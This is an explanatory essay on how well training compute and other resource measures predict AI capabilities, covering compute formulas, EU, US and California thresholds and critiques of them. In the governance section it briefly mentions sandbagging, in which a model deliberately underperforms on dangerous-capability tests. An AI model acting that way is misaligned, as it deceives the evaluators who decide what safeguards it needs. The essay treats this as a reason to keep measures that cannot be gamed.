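# How well resource-based capability reports predict what AI systems can do

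## What a resource-based capability report is

A resource-based capability report infers what a system can do from the resources it has rather than from its past performance. An AI system's resources include the computing power its developer used for training, the size of the model, the amount of text the model can take in at once, the tools it can use and the number of agents (models that act with little supervision) running together. The US military's C-ratings similarly grade a unit on its personnel, equipment and training. Resource-based reports are attractive mainly because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, when there is no model to test yet.

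The alternative is demonstrated performance, meaning results that a system produced on stated tasks, under stated conditions, scored against a stated standard.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a typical resource figure in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It estimated that Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. That figure alone describes a training run, and it becomes a capability report when someone adds the premise that models trained with more computation can do more. Epoch AI adds this premise when it describes training compute as a useful proxy for capability. EU law also relies on it when it presumes that models trained with more than a set amount of compute have "high-impact capabilities".

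One example of a test of demonstrated performance is The Last Ones, a long simulated cyberattack that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, uses to evaluate advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. Each model made five attempts, could use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, and was scored on the share of 32 milestones it reached. The institute has since reported that a version of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attack environments from start to finish. People could dispute whether the exercise resembles a real attack, but the claim that the model completed it does not depend on the model's size or training cost.

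The term "capability" fits this second kind of evidence better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", and a resource figure does not specify those conditions.

### Training compute and how to calculate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. People often confuse FLOP, a total, with FLOP per second, a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

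One way to estimate a model's training compute is therefore to ask how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. The other starts from the model and its data, and for most language models it comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the same coefficient and warns that the true count varies with the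 implementation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces. The model's training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure.

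The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses the number of parameters active per token instead of the total. Estimating their computation from the total parameter count can therefore give a figure that is much too high.

Different models can also share one compute figure, so the figure alone does not show how a developer divided compute between model size and training data. A model with 38 billion parameters and 330 billion training tokens would have the same 7.5 × 10²² FLOP as the Commission's example, with ten times the parameters and a tenth of the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens, and one of its methods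 pairs a billion parameters with 20 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The Commission's example has almost 870 tokens per parameter.

A larger gap between resources and capabilities opens after the main training run, during post-training, when developers refine a model, for instance by training it on examples of good answers or by rewarding correct solutions. Heim and Koessler say that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually takes around 1% as much compute as the main run, and took about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. Yet they cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A resource report can miss these gains. Epoch AI, for example, counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further post-training, even though R1 reasoned much better.

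That 1% figure dates from 2024 and is now less reliable. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre (not the Heim and Koessler paper with the same main title), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observe that the main run has become harder to separate from later stages. For example, developers now generate training data with other models, and someone has to decide which model that compute counts towards.

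### From resources to field outcomes

Several steps separate a system's resources from anything useful it does:

resources → configuration → benchmark score → realistic task → field outcome

Each arrow is a separate prediction, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

Configuration is everything people set up around a model for a task: instructions, tools, memory, number of agents and limits on use. Much of it sits in the harness, the software that feeds a model its task, runs its tools and manages its context. (Bengio and colleagues call this software "scaffolding".) Under a given configuration, an available resource may contribute nothing. One example is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. *Context Scaling* (2026) points out that filling a million-token window with static documentation can add many tokens but little that helps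 with the task. A good harness can also make up for a small window. McFadyen and colleagues' harness replaced earlier work with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, so models with windows as small as 200,000 tokens could keep working through budgets of up to 30 million.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard method of scoring. The score depends on the configuration as well as the model, and especially on the run-time budget, which is the tokens, attempts, time or money a system may spend on a task after training. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, has a publicly reported limit of 64,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million, nearly eighty times as many, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. On this benchmark and on others in mathematics and computer work, scores kept rising well past the usual limits, although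 training compute was the same at every budget. A low score may therefore reflect poor elicitation (evaluators' efforts to get a system's best performance) rather than a weak model.

Using a benchmark score to predict performance on realistic tasks, which closely resemble the work people would give a model in practice, assumes that the benchmark is a fair sample of that work. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names two conditions. The model must not have trained on the benchmark's own questions, and it must have learned the concepts behind them rather than a shortcut that happens to produce right answers. Developers find the first condition hard to guarantee when their training data covers so much of the internet. Correcting a benchmark's faulty questions is also not enough to show that its scores predict performance elsewhere. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes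 a benchmark's internal quality from its criterion validity, which is whether differences in score correspond to differences in an outside result that people care about. It also cites earlier work in which performance did not reliably carry over even between benchmarks of related abilities.

Field outcomes are what happens when people use the system, such as whether the pupil remembers the lesson or the repaired software keeps running. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that systems which help students complete tasks in the short term often fail to improve what the students retain. The system can do the task, but the outcome still disappoints because the exercise was meant to help students learn. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

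Prediction weakens with each step between training compute and field outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation is 0.8 between training compute and benchmark scores, between benchmark scores and performance on realistic tasks, and between performance on realistic tasks and field outcomes. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relation.) If the relations are linear and each quantity is related to field outcomes only through the next one, the correlation between compute and field outcomes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Squaring that gives the share of variation in outcomes that compute accounts for, which is roughly a quarter. Compute is therefore a rather weak predictor of field outcomes, even though each of the three correlations is strong by the standards of most social science.

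### When a rating counts as predictive

Predictive validity is how closely a rating given beforehand matches performance measured afterwards. The match can be close in several senses, and medical statisticians, who judge forecasts about patients, have useful terms for some of them.

One way to judge a rating is by its discrimination, meaning whether it puts cases in the right order. For a continuous outcome, *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* describes checking this by picking two patients at random and seeing whether the one with the higher predicted outcome also had the higher observed outcome. For AI models, the equivalent is to pick two and see whether the one with more training compute scored higher.

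A rating can predict the order of scores correctly but give little information about how far apart they are. Explained variation, often written R², is the share of the spread in scores that the rating accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed values. *Comparative analysis of molecular signatures reveals a hybrid approach in breast cancer* gives the example that if a model predicts a 40% risk of death for a group of similar patients, about 40% of them should die. A report that predicts an average of 80% for a set of AI systems that actually average 60% is badly calibrated, even if it ranks them all correctly.

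The remaining question is whether the rating predicts a ceiling or the score of a single system, a distinction that matters more for AI than for most medical forecasts. If ten models had the same training compute but different data, post-training and harnesses, their scores on a test might range from 30% to 70%, with only one model reaching 70%. It would then be true that models of this size can reach 70%, but predicting that score for each model would be wrong for nine of the ten, and 40 points too high for the weakest.

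Compute cannot rank any pair of these models or explain any of the variation between them, because all ten have the same amount. Good calibration is easier to achieve. A forecaster who knew the average could predict 50% for every model and be right on average, while missing the typical model by about 10 points. Predicting 70% for every model, as people do when they read a ceiling as a forecast, overshoots by 20 points on average.

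Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate ceilings of this kind from thousands of real models. Their capability boundary is the score that nearly all models built with a given amount of training compute stay at or below. More exactly, it is the 0.98 quantile: 98% of models should fall at or under the line and 2% above it. They draw the line as an S-shaped curve,

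q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, a and β set where the rise comes and how steep it is, and σ is the standard S-curve running from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure penalises a line that runs too low 49 times as heavily as one that runs too high by the same amount (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up to the top edge of the cloud of scores. They prefer this to the single best score at each level of compute because freak results are common.

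At 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the Grok-3 threshold, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems. These figures are not forecasts for a particular model, because Zhang and colleagues stress that scores vary substantially among models with similar compute. They also find that base models, before any post-training, often score lower than others trained with less compute. The ceiling after post-training rises much more regularly with compute, but it is based on the models they observed, and they note that a new training recipe could raise it.

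Which prediction someone needs depends on the decision they are making. An upper limit on what a model can do is quite useful to a regulator deciding which models to examine more closely, but it is not enough for a hospital choosing between two products, because the hospital will get one system in one configuration that performs somewhere below that limit.

How well compute appears to predict scores also depends on which models are compared. If we add ten more models to the ten imaginary ones, each with a hundred times the compute of its counterpart and a score 25 points higher, compute explains about half of the variation in scores across all twenty. The model with more compute scores higher in 90 of the 100 possible pairings between the two groups. Within either group, compute still explains none of the variation. A correlation weakens when the cases compared hardly differ on the predictor,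 which statisticians call range restriction. A researcher comparing models that range from small to the largest and a buyer comparing the three biggest on the market can therefore both be right even if they reach opposite conclusions about the same rating.

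## The case for rating AI systems by their resources

Regulators have to decide which models to examine before they have examined any of them. The candidates range from small university projects to the largest commercial systems, and training compute varies enormously across that range, so it is likely to help tell them apart. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

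### Why compute

The argument starts from scaling laws, the regular relations researchers have found between training compute and a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if the models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Their failures also matter more because people rely on them more.

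Capabilities do not always improve as smoothly as loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The article argues, however, that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or not.

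Evaluators facing a model larger than any before it may not know which abilities to test for, and they can rarely prove that an ability is absent. A compute threshold flags the model without anyone having to guess its abilities. This is probably the best reason to keep a resource measure even where good tests exist.

Compute is also easy to count, and it gives a single number that people can compare across different chips and software. Training data is harder to compare because it varies in quality and type as well as amount. The number of parameters is simple to count too, but Heim and Koessler point out that a mixture-of-experts design can raise it without making the model more capable, and that developers can remove parameters after training without necessarily making the model less capable. The European Commission's guidelines include both chip-based and model-based methods of estimating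 compute, so an auditor could check one against the other.

The industry still has no standard for counting training compute, and people disagree about what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because scaling laws describe that run and recounting for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

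The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them carefully and know early how much compute the runs will use. A regulator can therefore require developers to protect a model against theft while it is still being trained. Test results come too late for that, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler judged forecasts of them to be highly unreliable.

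Outsiders can also check the reported amount of computation. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and an auditor can calculate the total number of operations from those records without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking a capability result usually requires much more access, and the auditor may have to rerun the tests.

The argument also relies on compute being harder to manipulate than test scores. With the same training methods, a developer who uses less compute to stay below a threshold ends up with a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities without removing those abilities, or could choose convenient tests. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot change how much compute was used to train it. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP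 scores no better on a hacking test than models trained with a hundredth as much, evaluators have reason to doubt the result.

Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. They assume a rather optimistic price of $1.80 per chip-hour and leave out staff and earlier experiments. Estimates of full development costs are higher, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a range of $70 million to $290 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By either measure, a high threshold exempts most start-ups and university groups and applies to companies that can afford to comply.

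### A filter that triggers testing

Neither work proposes judging a model by compute alone. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because it is imperfectly linked to loss, as loss is to capabilities and capabilities are to risk. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society copes with attacks. The institute's article describes a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

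A compute threshold can work well as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, yet be inaccurate as a rating of what those models can do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 500 models are dangerous, and that 30 models exceed the threshold, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Evaluators who tested only those 30 would find 9 of the 10 dangerous models by testing 6% of the total. But anyone who treated the threshold as a rating and called all 30 dangerous would be wrong about 21 of them.

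Heim and Koessler conclude from this that regulators should attach less burdensome and more provisional requirements to cruder measures. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler accept a few precautions from the start, such as security against theft, if the developer can drop them once tests show that they are unnecessary.

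Regulators in other fields already use simple measures to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a fuller study. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. The number of users is used to select platforms for scrutiny, not to measure harm.

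### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act comes close to this design. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, evaluators should establish this with suitable technical methods, including benchmarks. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The legal category is therefore based on capability, and the compute threshold mainly determines who bears the burden of proof.

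The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act provides for both errors. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the quality of the training data and the number of users.

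The European Commission uses a much lower threshold to decide whether the rules for general-purpose models apply at all. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can, for example, generate language or turn text into images.

Once a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or its provider expects it to, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice must include the provider's compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

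Heim and Koessler think most of this fits their idea of a filter. The duty to reduce risks seems to go further, but they suggest that the codes of practice under the Act could tie particular safeguards to test results.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that they left the systemic-risk duties on their original timetable.

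In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the higher threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok-3, which probably passed the higher threshold.

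California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and counts later fine-tuning towards it. As enacted, it requires developers of models above this threshold to publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to these definitions by the start of 2027 and every year after that.

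The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 combined the same compute figure with a training cost above $100 million and required developers to write safety protocols and report incidents. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. Both states use financial thresholds to help limit the heaviest duties to companies that can meet them, a role Heim and Koessler expected compute to play.

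### What fails when the filter becomes a rating

Several steps of the argument support using resources as a filter but not as a capability rating. The clearest example is the correlation between compute and capability. It weakens when the models compared span a narrow range of compute, which affects a rating of similar models much more than a filter that separates small models from very large ones. Heim and Koessler's evidence is mostly about the broad trend, which doesn't establish how much of the variation in test scores compute explains.

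Unexpected abilities are an argument against using compute as a rating. If abilities can appear without warning as models grow, a model from a large training run is worth testing because the results are hard to predict from its compute.

A figure that a developer can calculate before training has a similar drawback, because it cannot reflect the post-training, tools and run-time budget that come later. This is a problem for a buyer of the finished product, but it hardly matters to a regulator who wants advance notice.

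Outside checks confirm how much compute a developer used, but not how capable the resulting model is. In the EU, even the compute figure still depends largely on what the developer reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories say that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Compute figures offer a safeguard against sandbagging because a model cannot change how much compute went into it, but a company can misreport the amount, so the safeguard is only as reliable as the records behind the figure.

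The argument that compute is hard to game holds only for developers who want a low figure. A company trying to avoid regulation would make its model worse by using less compute. But a company trying to impress customers can fairly easily raise its compute without improving its model, by training inefficiently or for longer than is useful. Once buyers or investors treat compute as a rating, developers have an incentive to inflate it, which the argument doesn't address.

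Companies that want a low figure can also get around the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that developers can shift compute from training to use, for instance by running a model several times on the same question and keeping the best answer. This can make a system equally capable with less training compute. Companies might also outsource part of the work or move it to a country with looser rules.

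### The costs of a misplaced threshold

A threshold that is too low makes developers pay for evaluations and security that their models do not need. It also stretches the regulator's staff across too many models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers were about to begin. If 40 models qualified, the unit would have less than one person for each. Providers run the required evaluations themselves, but the regulator still has to read the results and decide which to doubt.

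A threshold that is too high, or that measures the wrong thing, misses dangerous models, most obviously small specialised ones. The institute's article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known biochemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to catch them would cover a very large number of developers, and there is less evidence that compute predicts what such tools can do.

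Resource-based rules can also miss improvements to existing models. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so a company could improve a model considerably without reaching that threshold.

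Missing a dangerous model is harder to correct than flagging a harmless one. Further tests should clear a harmless model that the filter flags, but a dangerous model that it misses gets no further tests, and the mistake may become apparent only when something goes wrong. This is a reason to set the threshold low, up to a point. In the invented example above, suppose evaluators had to test another 170 models to find the tenth dangerous one. Lowering the threshold would be worthwhile if missing that model would be worse than running 170 more tests, as it surely would be for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But evaluators' time is limited, and the extra tests could mean less careful work on the 30 models that most need it.

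Even a well-chosen compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which algorithmic improvements had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, three years of progress equal a 16-fold increase in compute, so a model trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026 would perform like one trained with 10²⁵ in 2023. A regulator who wants to catch models at a fixed level of capability should therefore lower the threshold over time.

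The AI Act, however, is aimed at the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about four times a year, which would make the largest runs 64 times larger over the same three years. A regulator who wants to catch only the leading models should therefore raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler read the Act in this second way, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They also see a practical reason to raise the threshold: the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold reaches smaller and smaller companies.

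The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026. The scientific panel discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control at its meeting on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention a review of the threshold, though that does not rule one out.

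Some researchers would replace raw compute with "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A model's effective compute is the amount of compute that developers using older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because nobody agrees on how or when to measure performance. Calculating it also requires testing the finished model, so regulators would lose the early warning that made compute attractive.

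## The case for counting only demonstrated performance

Once evaluators have tested a finished model, it is unclear what its compute figure adds. California's governor made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations or whether officials should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

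Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the first full case against compute thresholds in July 2024. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that a FLOP count measures how many operations a developer applied to the data, not how well the resulting model performs. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents the argument more briefly for policymakers. It compares rating AI by compute to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage might go to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Cohere has a stake in the debate because it develops models itself, and some of the small models that Hooker praises for outperforming much larger ones, including Command R, are its own.

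### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's most direct evidence is a set of mismatches between size and performance. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Hooker credits better training data and post-training, which add little to the FLOP count.

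The comparisons are weaker than they look because they are based on parameter counts rather than FLOP. A small model can use as much training compute as a much larger one if its developer trains it on enough text. The better-performing models are also newer, so part of the gap is ordinary algorithmic progress, and a regulator could account for that progress by moving the threshold.

Hooker's argument about prediction avoids this problem. Scaling laws hold for loss, but researchers often get murky results when they try to predict performance on particular tasks, and they frequently fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. Code generation has improved fairly regularly across ten orders of magnitude of compute, which makes it much easier to predict than abilities that have improved erratically. A regulator who sets a threshold in advance has to extrapolate well beyond existing models, often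 for abilities that nobody has measured for long, and Hooker argues that researchers are worst at this kind of forecast.

### Where the extra capability comes from

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind jointly published an essay on why the link between compute and capability was breaking down. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the main run, in which a model learns to predict the next token) accounted for 90–99% of training compute, so a single total covered nearly all of a developer's training. The essay argues that developers now get much of their improvement from other kinds of training, so it is no longer enough for regulators to update their compute thresholds from time to time. Such updates would have been enough if pre-training had merely become more efficient.

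The clearest example is reasoning training. Developers have a model write out long attempts at problems, then adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers. The essay compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with o1-high, a counterpart with reasoning training and more time to work on each question. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The essay estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

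A compute rating would badly underestimate o1-high's gain. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute normally adds 15 points on GPQA Diamond. A 10% increase would then add 15 × log₁₀(1.1), or about 0.6 points, but the real gain was 29. Getting 29 points from scale alone would take about 86 times the compute. The EU guidelines also let providers' compute estimates be wrong by up to 30%, so the extra training that produced o1-high could fall within that margin.

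The comparison relies on best guesses about o1-high's compute, which OpenAI has not published, and its base model, which is not certain to be GPT-4o. A mistake about the compute would not change much. If o1-high had used twice as much as GPT-4o, the hypothetical trend would still predict a gain of only 4.5 points. A mistake about the base model would be more serious, because some of the improvement might come from a stronger starting point. The 29 points also combine the effects of reasoning training and a larger run-time budget, which the comparison cannot separate.

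The essay's other example is easier to interpret because it follows one model through training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, when its reasoning training began, and 71% after 8,000 steps. This training used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. DeepSeek is also unusually open about its methods. Erben and colleagues found that the other developers of reasoning models had not shared details of how they trained their models or divided their compute.

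Distillation can also make a model's training compute a poor guide to its performance. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", which give the student more information than ordinary text would. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But that 3% leaves out the training of the teacher, without which the student could not have learned so much. Producing DistilBERT from nothing took about 103% of BERT's training compute.

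Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, although the essay calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Most of the text came from a stronger model, GPT-4o, so phi-4 also benefited from another company's training run. Models can also filter existing data, add reasoning steps to simple problems or build entire practice tasks with their own tools and marking schemes. Kimi K2's developers used models to build such tasks, and it is hard to say how much of the work belongs in a FLOP count.

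During reinforcement learning, a separate reward model scores the main model's answers. If the reward model gives high scores to bad answers, the main model learns to produce them. Training a reward model can be expensive, since a developer may first have to generate millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward model when one of the company's systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

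Finally, a model can become more useful after training has ended. Anthropic's Claude Code gives the Claude model access to coding tools and databases, which makes it a much better programmer with no additional training compute. More run-time computation can have a similar effect. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount can usually make up for about a hundredfold difference in training compute.

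### What the counting rules leave out

A regulator could respond by counting more of this work, and existing rules differ in how much of it they try to count. California's SB 53 includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The essay describes President Biden's order as combining pre-training and post-training, but Pistillo and Villalobos think the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

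| Does the total include this compute? | Biden's order (revoked) | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training and other fine-tuning | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Unclear | No | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data | No | Yes, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Tools and run-time computation | No | No | Not mentioned |

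The European Commission gives the most detailed instructions for counting compute. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Compute for public synthetic data does not count, since developers may not be able to tell it from other public text. The Commission also leaves out failed experiments, even when researchers learn from them how to train a better model.

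Counting all the compute behind a model would create new errors. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it to distil ten students of different sizes. If each student's total includes the teacher, every total is at least 10²⁶ FLOP, even for a student small enough to run on a phone. Excluding the teacher may make even the best student look harmless. Hooker finds a similar problem in systems that pass a task through several models. Each model may be weak and fall below the compute threshold, while the whole system is much more capable.

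Even a complete total would count every operation equally, but the GPT-4o comparison suggests that reasoning training improves a model far more per FLOP than additional pre-training does. A better formula would weight each kind of training separately. According to the essay, nobody yet understands these contributions well enough to choose the weights, partly because they interact: reasoning training works better on a strong base model, and better still with a good reward model.

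### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. A buyer who ranked the two by training compute would probably have chosen the worse model.

Epoch AI attributes this to how little compute developers had been using for post-training, which for most language models was about 1% of what they used for pre-training. New reasoning methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could match it for $20 million and $2 million, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

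OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training experiments are slower and more expensive on larger models and it faced pressure from competitors. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the methods, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

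These figures are estimates too. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The reversal also applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included. Comparing the company's total research compute might have put the two models in the right order. But that total measures the company's research effort, and it could not distinguish between two models that the same laboratory released in the same year.

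### When the figure becomes a target

Hooker also invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Her example is the Soviet five-year plans, which set factories targets for quantity. Production grew, but many of the goods were so poor that people threw them away. Rating models by compute could reward the same kind of waste, while a legal compute threshold gives developers a reason to keep the figure low.

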